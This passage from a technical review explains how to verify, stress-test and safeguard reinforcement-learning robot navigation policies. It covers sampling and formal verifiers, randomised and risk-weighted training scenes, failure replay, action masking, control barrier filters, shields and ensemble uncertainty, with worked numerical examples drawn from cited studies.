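The 2020 method is faster than formal verification but gives no guarantee. It estimates the range of each output from a few sample points, which avoids the loose bounds in the example above. For one ACAS network, an output varied by about 0.0091 over the full region. The guaranteed bounds spanned 11, far too wide to be useful without further splitting. Bounds from 20 samples spanned 0.0063, which was too narrow and could hide a violation. On three ACAS queries, the sampling method came within 1 percentage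 point of the formal safe rate and was about five times faster.

Corsi and colleagues also tracked the safe rate while training a TurtleBot with Rainbow, which combines DQN with several refinements, so their results are direct evidence about the DQN family. Two properties required the robot to turn away from obstacles in front and to one side. The safe rate was high at first, when the robot hardly moved, and then rose and fell with the success rate. Late in training, the safe rate dropped while the robot was still succeeding, because the policy had begun to take shorter paths closer to obstacles. A reward that favours quick arrival and doesn't penalize closeness would likely have this effect.

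A low violation rate does not mean that failures are rare in use. Suppose a policy drives into an obstacle straight ahead only if all six other beams read more than 0.9 metres. In the query above, each of those readings can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1, so such inputs make up

(0.1 / 0.8)⁶ ≈ 0.0004%

of the region. But a thin post on an open floor produces exactly these readings, so the robot would hit every post it met in an open room. Corsi and colleagues themselves warn that the rates are not probabilities of failure, since some readings are far more common than others.

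Sampling makes this problem worse. In the PPO study with moving cylinders, Marzari and colleagues used 10,000 random points to estimate violations, which they then penalized during training. With the thin-post fault, 10,000 random points from the whole region would have only about a 4% chance of including a violation. A verifier that checks for any violation would find the fault.

Someone also has to choose the regions. Marzari and colleagues note that earlier studies used only three to five handwritten properties, which cannot cover every kind of collision. They instead turn each collision in training into a new property, which combines the readings just before the collision with the action that caused it. This saves work and covers situations that the designer overlooked, but only those that occur in the simulator. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe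 Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) also uses the unsafe regions after training, to build a run-time safeguard.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Network size limits the verification of single decisions much less than it did in 2022. The TurtleBot's network has 483 parameters, while networks in the 2026 competition had up to 138 million. The table gives the best result on four sets of queries, counting a query as solved if it ended in a proof or a violation.

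| Networks | Parameters | What varies in the query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five numbers describing the aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny movements of the camera | 99 of 100 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | Distance to the vehicle and four image settings | 20 of 21 |
| Photo classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

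When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, the time limit was under two minutes per query, and three tools solved them all. Two people built one of these tools over two months using an AI coding agent. The photo queries are harder than a random selection because their designers removed many easy ones.

The main difficulty with camera input is describing the region of inputs to check. A lidar query can define "an obstacle close ahead" with a few inequalities, but no simple range of pixel values contains every picture of a person ahead and nothing else. Most image queries therefore cover small changes to a single picture. In the indoor set, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A proof for such small movements provides almost no assurance about the next picture a moving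 robot will take.

For the vehicle images, a second network placed in front of the one under test gets around this. It generates a picture from a distance and four other numbers, so a query can cover a range of distances. The proof holds for every picture the second network can generate from inputs within the queried ranges. The proof doesn't cover a vehicle that looks different from all of those pictures, which is the case that matters most for unfamiliar obstacles.

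Verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, one of the leading tools gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, 86 of them on a single set of queries about text, and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the reported input, but a false proof is much harder to detect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

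Verification of robot policies still falls short of these results when a query covers many steps. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses a TurtleBot 3, trains its policy with TD3, and limits the hidden layers to 26 units to keep verification tractable. A comparable DQN would face the same limit, because the difficulty comes from the network and the number of steps rather than the training algorithm. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports more generally that many tools handle only networks with few layers and no memory.

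Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on the network's internal state as well as its sensor readings. If a verifier allows each number in that state to take any value in a range, it may report faults that cannot happen, since many combinations of values could never arise from a real sequence of readings. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, collect internal states from the policy's own runs and train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. Their method then estimates how often those states lead to the wrong action. The estimate has a stated margin of error but is not a proof, and it depends on how well the runs represent what the robot will meet.

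To verify that a policy avoids moving obstacles over time, a tool also needs a rule for how the obstacles move. It has to calculate every position the robot and the obstacles could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Small overestimates accumulate, and after enough steps the calculated ranges of positions become so wide that they include collisions that could never happen. If people turn more sharply than the rule allows, the proof doesn't apply to them.

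### Letting an optimiser control the obstacles

Stress testing by search works on the whole simulation, not just the network. An optimiser varies conditions outside the robot's control, such as pedestrian movements or sensor errors, and searches for a sequence that ends in a collision. The method only has to run the policy, so it can also test systems with cameras, memory and moving obstacles over many steps.

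Any robot will collide if the obstacles behave strangely enough, so the search should favour likely sequences of obstacle movements. Suppose that each second, a simulated pedestrian has a 90% chance of walking straight on, a 5% chance of swerving left and a 5% chance of swerving right. A particular three-second path with one swerve has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4%. A particular path with three swerves has a probability of one in 8,000. If both lead to a collision, the first is the more important discovery.

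Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search for failures as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the system's surroundings and tries to find the most likely path to a failure. They applied this method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find likely mid-air near misses. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. There, deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than Monte Carlo tree search did, with less computation.

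The most likely collisions are sometimes less useful than others for finding flaws in a policy. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. Testers learn nothing about a car's policy from a collision in which a pedestrian steps in front of the car at the last moment. When the researchers added knowledge about driving to the search's reward, it found a larger and more varied set of failures in a driving policy.

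These studies tested aircraft and cars, so they provide no failure rate for a DQN robot. The method should also work for one, because it does not depend on how the policy learned. A DQN may be easier to test this way than a policy that acts partly at random, because any collision the search finds will happen again on every replay if the simulator has no other randomness.

The search can find only failures that arise from variables the optimiser can change. If it controls how pedestrians walk but every pedestrian is a cylinder of the same width, the search will not reveal that the policy hits wider ones. The optimiser must therefore be able to vary obstacle size, shape and top speed, and the designer has to decide how likely each value is. A search that finds no collision is also weaker evidence of safety than a proof, because a better optimiser might have found a collision.

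Lee and colleagues also describe a version that searches for situations in which one of two systems fails and the other does not. This would suit a DQN after further training. Even if the average success rate is unchanged, the search can target obstacles that the old network avoided and the new one hits.

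## Training on more varied obstacles

Once a search has found obstacles that a policy hits, the obvious remedy is to add similar obstacles to training. Designers can widen the range of obstacles in the simulator, which gives the network situations it has never experienced. Ordinary training contains few dangerous moments, so designers can also arrange dangerous encounters more often or have the robot practise the situations in which it crashed.

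### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties at random during training. These can include the width, shape, number and speed of obstacles, the sensor noise and the robot's weight. If every training pillar has the same width, the network can learn Q-values that suit only that width. Varying the width forces it to learn how the best action depends on the distance readings.

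Unusual obstacles also have to be common enough in training to change the best policy. In the earlier detour example, the shortcut is the better choice as long as it ends in a collision less than 0.45% of the time. Suppose the robot cannot tell wide obstacles from narrow ones, and the shortcut hits only the wide ones. If 1 obstacle in 100 is wide, the detour is better and the robot learns to keep its distance. If only 1 in 1,000 is wide, the shortcut is still better, and the robot will hit every wide obstacle it meets.

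Varying each property independently leaves extreme combinations rare. If width, speed and number each fall in the top tenth of their range in 10% of episodes, all three do so in only one episode in 1,000.

In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Robot Navigation Generalization through Scenario Augmentation*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used one simulated room in place of many, because building different rooms takes work. In some episodes, their program picks a scale factor, multiplies the distances the policy receives by it and divides the robot's forward speed by it. With a factor of 2, a wall 0.3 metres away appears to be 0.6 metres away, and a command to drive 5 centimetres moves the robot 2.5 centimetres. The robot's simulated body shrinks to match, so the experience is like driving through a room twice as large.

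Wang and colleagues trained policies with SAC in a single room 8 metres square. Policies with and without rescaling did about equally well there, but only the rescaled ones also did well in three other rooms. In a real corridor and open room, the rescaled policy reached all five goals in 53 seconds, while four comparison policies reached two to four goals and took 83 to 101 seconds. Changing the reward or the algorithm made less difference, so the team concluded that too few training scenes were the main cause of poor behaviour in new rooms. None of the five policies collided on the real-world course, so those results mostly show differences in detours and missed goals.

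Rescaling also keeps all proportions the same, so it cannot widen a box without widening the gaps beside it. The method should work with DQN, because rescaled steps can go into the replay memory like any others and turning on the spot needs no rescaling.

### A drone that trained on simple shapes

The most encouraging result comes from *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Lee, Rathod and colleagues, 2025), which trained a quadrotor with a depth camera among randomly generated spheres, cylinders and boxes, while also varying its starting position, target speed and the strength of gravity. The policy then made 20 outdoor flights (15 in a flight arena and 5 among trees with dense undergrowth) and covered 589 metres at up to 4 metres per second without a collision.

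Twenty flights without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of about 14% per flight, by the formula for clean runs. In the larger test, which was simulated, the drone succeeded in 86% of flights across 11 realistic environments it had not trained in. It did poorly in a maze-like mine, as did the two comparison policies, and it has difficulty backtracking. Training on more shapes might not help there, because a maze differs from ordinary clutter in how its walls are arranged, and escaping one may require remembering which passages were dead ends.

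The comparison policies also trained only on simple shapes but succeeded much less often, so the shapes alone do not explain the success rate. The better policy was also rewarded for facing the direction it was flying and for following the shortest route around obstacles. That route came from a map during training, but the finished policy flies without a map.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of randomising gravity. The real drone needed about 15% more thrust to hover than the simulator predicted. A policy trained with constant gravity lost height as soon as it took control, while one trained with varying gravity corrected the error. The mismatch was about one standard deviation of the variation in training, well within the range that the policy had practised. They did not run a similar test for obstacle shapes, so it is unclear how much the variety of shapes contributed.

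The team trained the policy by calculating gradients through the simulator, which DQN does not do. The result shows that a depth-camera policy trained on simple shapes can avoid real trees, but a DQN might learn less from the same scenes.

### Obstacle density

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an AI system designed and ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot with 64 lidar beams. The robot trained among cylinders 0.6 metres wide, at an average density of 0.04 per square metre, and then faced densities from 0.01 to 0.16. In preliminary tests, the highest density lowered performance by tens of percentage points, while changing the obstacles' shape or size, or the room's size, lowered it by less than 10.

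The spacing between obstacles helps explain why. When obstacles are placed at random, the average distance from one obstacle's centre to its nearest neighbour's is 1 / (2√density), or 2.5 metres at the training density and 1.25 metres at the highest. Subtracting the width of a cylinder leaves a gap of 1.9 metres at the training density, about three times the robot's width of 0.6 metres. At the highest density the gap is 0.65 metres, which the robot can barely fit through.

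Extra width mattered more for Hao's robot arm, which could not detect its pillars, than for a robot with lidar, which detects a wider cylinder sooner. A designer should therefore first vary the obstacle properties that the sensors cannot detect and those that make gaps narrower.

The table shows how training choices affected the success rate, averaged over six densities with the dense ones counting more.

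| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) on recorded routes | 63.0 |
| Imitating a planner, with readings altered to mimic other densities | 74.0 |
| Imitating a planner | 78.7 |
| PPO | 83.0 |
| PPO, with planned routes available during training | 85.8 |
| Imitating a planner that also brakes and sidesteps | 91.0 |

The largest gain came from better examples of how to avoid obstacles. The original planner never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps, so the policy that imitated it had no examples of sidestepping. Zhang and colleagues report that new recordings with braking and sidestepping raised the score by 12 points.

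Altering the lidar readings to mimic other densities made the policy worse because training also rewarded it for giving the same output with or without the alteration. The policy learned to react less to its lidar, which halved the effect of the readings on its steering. Altering readings is not always harmful. In another experiment, a policy trained with a similar method scored 80.8, against 78.8 for a matched policy trained without it, though this gain is too small to be conclusive.

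The project's rules fixed the training density at 0.04, so these experiments don't show how much training in denser scenes would have helped. The finding about the planner's habits also depends on the policy learning by imitation. A DQN learns by trying actions itself, so it doesn't inherit a planner's habits, but it can only choose from its list of actions, and the TurtleBot therefore cannot learn to sidestep, however varied its obstacles are.

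### Why ordinary training contains few dangerous moments

A collision normally ends the episode, so the robot spends little time in positions where it is about to crash, and it reaches them less often as it improves. If the TurtleBot collides in 2% of its episodes and an episode lasts 50 steps, only one step in 2,500 is a collision. Its replay memory then holds about two collisions, and roughly one training batch in 20 includes one.

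Placing obstacles at random produces many encounters that teach the robot little. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, measured this with collision risk, the share of 121 combinations of acceleration and steering that would lead to a collision if the robot held each one constant. Of 64,000 randomly generated scenes with five moving obstacles, 36% had a risk of zero, and another 24% had a risk of one, where every combination led to a collision. Only the remaining 40% offered a choice between a safe action and an unsafe one, and many of those involved just one threatening obstacle.

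(A risk of one does not quite prove that a crash is unavoidable, because a real robot can change its steering partway through.)

### Choosing scenes by their risk

Hart and Okhrin controlled the difficulty of training by generating 5 million short scenes and drawing episodes from them according to each scene's risk. They trained 21 policies with TD3, using seven distributions of risk and three mixtures of one, two and three obstacles. Performance rose with the share of high-risk scenes and with the number of obstacles. A policy trained with random placement solved about 70% to 75% of the 2,000 test scenes, clearly fewer than the best of the 21.

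The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method. The test scenes came from the same kind of generator as the risk-based training scenes, with all levels of risk equally common, so they were less familiar to the policy trained with random placement, which also had longer episodes and a different reward. The differences among the 21 policies are better evidence, because those policies differed only in their mixture of training scenes.

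Hart and Okhrin also trained policies on narrow bands of risk, with ten policies per band. Policies trained only on risks below 0.2 did worst, but even those trained only on risks above 0.8 did worse than policies trained on the full range. Hart and Okhrin recommend covering every level of risk, with most scenes near the high end.

This method should carry over to DQN because it changes only the training scenes. The measure of risk would need adapting to a robot with a few discrete actions. For the TurtleBot, a designer could try all 81 four-step sequences of its three actions and count how many end in a collision.

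### Restarting just before the crash

Another approach is to let the robot retry the situations in which it failed. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a four-legged robot trained with PPO. The simulator continuously saves the last 2 seconds of movement. When a collision ends an episode, the next one has an 80% chance of starting about 2 seconds before the crash, with the robot's position and speed restored. Early in training, only 10% of collisions end the episode, so the robot can explore. The share rises to as much as 50% as the robot gets better at reaching its goals.

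In the most cluttered test rooms, the robot trained with these restarts reached the goal in 90% of trials and collided in 5%, compared with 83% and 8% without them. In the easiest rooms, both versions succeeded every time. The gain in success is fairly convincing, but with 300 trials per version, the difference in collisions could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that longer training would not replace the restarts because it would mostly add experience of open space. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The robot still tends to get stuck in complex mazes and dead ends.

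*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. After a first collision, the robot continues toward the same goal from where it is, and the simulator resets only after a second collision. Each result is an average over ten policies trained with SAC for 50,000 steps. In an unseen room, the success rate was 80% with the delayed reset and 74% with an immediate one. Policies trained with the delay also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner. The main benefit was faster learning, so the gap in success rate might shrink with longer training. The paper does not separate collisions from timeouts.

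Allowing 50 collisions before a reset was worse than resetting after the first. A robot stuck against a box can produce dozens of nearly identical crashes, which take up space in the replay memory without adding information. Discarding collisions at almost the same heading as the previous one made the exact limit much less important.

A DQN that uses delayed resets must still treat each collision as the end of an episode when it calculates targets. In this study, a collision earns a reward of −10 and reaching the goal earns 10. Suppose the robot hits a box, backs off and reaches a position worth 8. If the program treats the crash as an ordinary step, the target with γ = 0.99 is −10 + 0.99 × 8 = −2.08, so the crash is penalized much less. Treating the crash as the end of the episode keeps the target at −10. Wang and colleagues also exclude the first collision-free step after a crash from the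 replay memory, because a robot in use would never continue from there.

Both reset rules should work with DQN. A DQN can reuse a stored near-collision many times, so it might need fewer restarts than PPO, but repetitive crashes could also do more harm. If obstacles move, the simulator must restore their positions and speeds too, or the robot will practise a different encounter.

### Keeping failures in a DQN's memory

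Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that DQNs can keep returning to disasters they had learned to avoid. Once a policy avoids a disaster, newer steps replace the old examples in its replay memory, and nothing then stops its Q-values from drifting back. A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the memory along with the examples.

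To remedy this, Lipton and colleagues keep a separate, permanent store of the situations that came shortly before a disaster. A second network learns from it to predict the probability of a disaster within the next few steps, and training subtracts a multiple of that probability from the DQN's target. The effect is similar to a learned proximity penalty. They prove that this lowers average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous situations. The guarantee is weaker for a robot working in narrow corridors, because it is often close to a collision. They tested the method on toy problems and Atari games, and the largest improvement was in Freeway.

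Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN to brake for pedestrians. They stored collisions in a "trauma memory" and added ten of them to every ordinary training sample of 32 steps. The total reward settled at a high level after 2,000 episodes with this memory, but kept fluctuating without it. In tests with 10,000 trials per condition, the trained DQN had no collisions when it had more than 1.5 seconds to react. The paper compares training with and without the memory only by reward, so it is unclear how many collisions the memory prevented.

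Adding collisions can also make a DQN too cautious. In the earlier example with a single distance reading, 10% of obstacles were approaching and driving forward had an average value of 0.44, compared with 0.3 for turning. If the training samples contain three times as many crashes but the same number of safe passes, the crashes make up 25% and the average becomes

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.20

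Repeating crashes in the training data can make the robot turn away from every obstacle, even though the world has not changed. This happens only when the same sensor reading can lead to different outcomes. If the readings fully determine the outcome, repeating a crash helps the network learn the correct value sooner and does not distort it. A robot with good velocity information can make better use of extra crashes because its readings predict outcomes more reliably.

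An experiment in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) may illustrate such caution, though its agent had a separate policy output and was not a DQN. Some episodes began from the starting points of earlier failed ones. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. These restarts gave less concentrated practice than restarting 2 seconds before a crash, because they went back to the beginning of the episode.

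Training on failed drives can increase collisions. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* tests three ways of training IQL on recorded drives. IQL learns values from a fixed set of recordings, then imitates the recorded actions it estimates to be best. Training on successful drives alone gave a collision rate of 12.3% across three simulated rooms. Making failed drives a tenth of the data raised the rate to 14.8%. When failed drives were used only to learn the values, and the policy imitated only successful drives, the rate was 10.9%.

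The better method also cut the share of failures in each value update to 1.5%, so the separation may not account for all of the improvement. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The separation cannot be used in DQN, which has no policy network to imitate bad actions. In DQN, a recorded crash simply lowers the value of the action that caused it. The number of failures to include is still a relevant choice for DQN, as the calculation above shows.

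### Starting with easy scenes

A curriculum presents scenes from easiest to hardest, so the robot can learn to reach goals before it has to squeeze through gaps. The quadrotor spent its first 500 training updates in an empty space with no collision penalty, which kept the early learning stable. A curriculum can also let a policy learn a hard mixture that it would fail at every time if it started there.

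A robot trained in stages may forget what it learned in the earlier ones. In the experiments with rescaled rooms, one SAC policy trained in a second room before moving to the main one, then did poorly on the tasks that the earlier training should have helped with. Wilson's staged policy also did poorly when it returned to a small arena, and brief retraining could make it worse.

A DQN with a short memory has the same problem. At 50 steps per episode, the TurtleBot's memory holds only the last 100 episodes, so it contains no easy scenes 100 episodes after the curriculum moves on. Keeping some easy scenes in training, or reserving part of the memory for them, should reduce the forgetting. Earlier scenes also have to keep appearing when training with PPO.

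### What the designers leave out

Randomisation covers only the properties that designers choose to vary, within the ranges they set. Hart and Okhrin's obstacles are all discs that move in straight lines, with at most three in a training scene. In Chae and colleagues' braking study, pedestrians cross the road at 2 to 4 metres per second, so the DQN never trained with anyone crossing at a normal walking pace. Its thousands of trials without an avoidable collision provide no direct evidence about how it would respond to pedestrians at that pace.

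Training on a wider range of obstacles takes longer and gives a network of fixed size more situations to fit, and some of the new scenes may be impossible to solve. The policy can also become too cautious if its sensors cannot distinguish the new obstacles from the old ones.

If a policy hit thin poles and was then trained on thousands of them, a good score on poles no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar obstacles. Designers therefore need to keep some kinds of obstacle out of training, and to replace them with new kinds once the test results have influenced the design.

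## Safeguards that act while the robot is moving

A robot will eventually meet an obstacle that was not in its training, however varied that training was. A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action the policy chooses before the robot carries it out, and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. The filter does not change the policy, so the policy's mistakes remain.

### Removing unsafe actions

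The simplest filter, action masking, suits DQN well because the network already scores every action. A separate rule removes the actions it classifies as unsafe, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

In the earlier example, the robot hit a thin pole because driving forward had a Q-value of 0.35 and turning left only 0.28. If a rule removes "forward" whenever the middle lidar beam reads less than 0.2 metres, the robot correctly turns left instead. The network still overrates driving forward, but the error no longer causes a crash.

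The designer also has to decide what happens when the rule removes every action. Programs often remove an action by setting its Q-value to minus infinity. If all three values are minus infinity, common software often breaks the tie by returning the first action in the list. If that action is "forward", the robot drives ahead when every option is dangerous. A better fallback is to stop or, failing that, to take the action that delays the collision longest.

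A robot that can turn on the spot will rarely need the fallback among static obstacles. Xie and colleagues' camera robot would need it whenever it got too close to a wall, because all ten of its actions moved it forward. To prevent that, the rule has to cover several steps and allow an action only if a safe sequence of actions can follow it.

Masking can also turn a collision into an endless loop. After the robot has turned left from the pole, turning right would bring it back to a position to which the network assigns a value of 0.35. If the network assigns only 0.30 to driving forward on the new heading, the robot turns right and faces the pole again. The mask removes "forward", so the robot turns left, and the cycle repeats. Replacing collisions with loops lowers the collision rate without raising the success rate.

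Training with the rule switched on can correct those values if the Q-learning target also excludes the removed actions. Suppose "forward" beside a wall starts with a value of 0.8. The rule never lets the robot try it, so no crash lowers that value. If the target takes its maximum over all actions, driving up to the wall appears to be worth 0.79. If the target uses only the permitted actions, and the best of those is worth 0.3, driving up to the wall appears to be worth 0.30.

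### Limiting the approach speed

A control barrier function restricts the robot gradually instead of forbidding whole actions. Let h be the clearance beyond a chosen safe distance, so that h is zero at the safe distance and negative inside it. The filter accepts a movement only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer sets. The robot may approach quickly while h is large, but it must slow down as h shrinks.

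Take a robot 1 metre from a wall, with a safe distance of 0.2 metres and α = 0.75 per second. Then h is 0.8 metres. Driving straight at the wall reduces h at the robot's own speed v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 metres per second

At 0.4 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.15 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres it is zero. Driving parallel to the wall leaves h unchanged, so the condition doesn't limit speed in that direction.

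An approaching obstacle's speed counts toward the limit on how fast the gap may close. If a person 1 metre away approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the robot may drive toward them at no more than 0.1. If they approach at 1 metre per second, the robot must back away at 0.4 or faster. A filter that treats the person as stationary would still let the robot advance at 0.6, and the gap would then close at 1.6 metres per second, almost three times the limit.

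The condition also assumes that the robot can slow down when it needs to. A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second that can slow by only 0.2 metres per second each second needs 0.9 metres to stop. It has 0.8 metres before it reaches the safe distance, so the condition holds now, but soon no available action will satisfy it. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) describes this short-sightedness as inherent in standard barrier functions. Its alternative trains a policy to satisfy the condition over a predicted series of future steps, so the robot doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem as it drives. But the protection then depends on another trained network, which may also fail on unfamiliar obstacles.

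For a DQN, the filter can remove every action that breaks the condition. Because the robot moves in fixed steps, the condition limits the fraction by which one step may reduce h. If that limit is 20%, the TurtleBot can take a 5-centimetre step straight toward a wall only when h is at least 25 centimetres. It therefore stays at least 20 centimetres outside the safe distance, whereas a robot that can choose any speed could creep nearer. Having only a few actions makes the filter more cautious, which could keep the robot out of narrow gaps.

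### A humanoid among ladders and hanging tubes

In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a real humanoid robot steered by a PPO policy. The filter converts lidar readings into a flat grid of 5-centimetre cells and calculates a smooth function h that is zero at the edge of the occupied space, after allowing for the robot's width. It then changes the policy's velocity command as little as possible while satisfying the barrier condition, with α = 0.75.

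The robot faced solid obstacles like those in training, then ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out, and finally thin tubes hanging at head height. It made ten runs in each setting with the filter and ten without, using the same starting points and goals.

| Obstacles | Collisions, policy alone | Collisions, with filter | Average time, policy alone | Average time, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
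| Like those in training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in all 60 runs despite six collisions, because touching a tube did not end a run. The success rate therefore does not reflect these collisions.

Across the two unfamiliar settings, the policy alone collided in 6 of 20 runs and the filtered version in none. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the filter very probably helped. The ladder result alone is much weaker evidence. The filtered version's true collision rate could still be as high as 14%, as with the quadrotor's 20 outdoor flights. The benefit should carry over to DQN because the filter works on the chosen movement, regardless of how the policy learned to choose it.

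The filter cannot protect the robot from obstacles that the lidar misses. In one trial, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them. The TurtleBot's lidar can also miss a chair leg that falls between two beams. A stricter filter wouldn't help in either case, but a second kind of sensor might. For example, an ultrasonic sensor can detect glass because ultrasound reflects off it.

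The obstacles in this comparison were stationary, and the filter's condition has no term for obstacle movement, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with people. Flattening the scene into a grid could also make a passable route appear blocked, although the team did not see this happen.

### A shield that switches itself off

Checking every action can take much longer than choosing one. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the added time with PPO policies in two navigation tasks. Their shield checks each proposed action against a set of logical safety rules and substitutes a safe action if the proposed one breaks a rule.

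In the simpler task, an agent crosses a two-dimensional space to a target. The five best of more than 250 policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each of the five acts unsafely. Corsi and colleagues then measured collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without the shield, which are too low for 100 collision-free trials to rule out. The shield eliminated the collisions but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of that time was spent checking actions that were already safe.

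The remedy is to run the verifier before deployment to find the regions of sensor input in which every action the policy chooses is provably safe. The shield stays off in those regions. The verification takes about two hours per policy and leaves tens of thousands of small regions that might be unsafe. Merging these into fewer, larger regions lets the robot check quickly whether its current sensor input falls in one. The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and the computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the policy alone.

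In the second task, a robot navigated an unknown arena with local sensors. Three of the five policies needed the shield on 1% to 3% of steps, while the other two needed it on more than half, so policies that look equally good can differ greatly in how much protection they need. The team skipped the formal proofs in this task to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

The method should also work for a small DQN, since a verifier can compare Q-values directly. The method's guarantee depends on safety rules that someone has to write from an accurate description of how the robot and its surroundings move.

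### Slowing down when networks disagree

Another kind of safeguard tries to detect unfamiliar situations, even if no rule describes the danger. A single network gives no sign that a situation is unfamiliar, but comparing several networks can reveal it. Bootstrapping trains each network on its own random sample of the same experience. Each sample is as large as the original, but some steps are repeated and about 37% are missing. The networks tend to disagree more in situations with fewer examples.

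Dropout can help detect unfamiliar inputs with less computation. It switches off random units in the network, normally only during training, but it can also be left on while the robot drives. Running the network several times on the same input then gives a range of predictions, and a wide range suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, combined the two methods. Their networks take a camera image and a planned series of movements and predict whether a collision will follow. The robot calculates

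risk = L(average + λ · spread)

where the average and the spread (standard deviation) come from the networks' raw outputs, λ sets the degree of caution, and L converts any number into a probability. The cost of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so the robot can reduce its expected cost by slowing down.

Suppose the average output is −2. If the networks agree, the risk is L(−2), or 12%. If the spread is 2 and λ is 1, the risk is L(0), or 50%. Suppose also that the robot's target speed is 1.2 metres per second, and that the penalty is 1 for each metre per second below the target and twice the square of the robot's speed for a collision. The speed with the lowest expected penalty is 1.2 metres per second at 12% risk but only 0.5 at 50%. The average output is the same in both cases, so the robot slows down only because the networks disagree.

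Kahn and colleagues wanted robots to crash more gently while learning. In simulation, a drone that accounted for uncertainty crashed at lower speeds during training. To test whether it was simply more cautious in general, they replaced the uncertainty estimate with a fixed number. Small fixed numbers did not improve safety. A large one did, but only by making the drone much slower, so the original gain came from the uncertainty estimates.

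During training, a real radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when it used the estimates, but the team trained it only twice per setting. After training, the car drove without a collision in almost 70% of runs whether or not it used the estimates. This is evidence that the estimates make crashes during training gentler, but not that they help the car avoid collisions afterwards.

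*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) applied the idea to moving obstacles. It used five networks with memory and ran each 20 times with dropout, which gave 100 predictions for each of 11 possible movements. Each movement's penalty is 25 times its average collision probability, plus 200 times the variance of the predictions, plus twice the time to the goal.

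If every prediction is 10%, the variance is zero. If four-fifths of the predictions are zero and the rest are 50%, the average is still 10%, but the variance is 0.04, which adds 8 to the cost. The robot would accept a detour of up to 4 seconds to avoid that disagreement.

The team trained the system with one simulated obstacle that also avoided the robot, then disturbed the sensor input in ways the system had not encountered in training. The uncertainty in the table is the total variance over the 11 movements, which cannot exceed about 2.75.

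| Sensor input | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with ignoring uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random errors added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of readings missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four unfamiliar conditions, but collisions fell in only three. The exception was missing readings, where collisions did not fall even though the robot was more uncertain than with random errors. Detecting an unfamiliar situation helps only if the robot can take a safer action.

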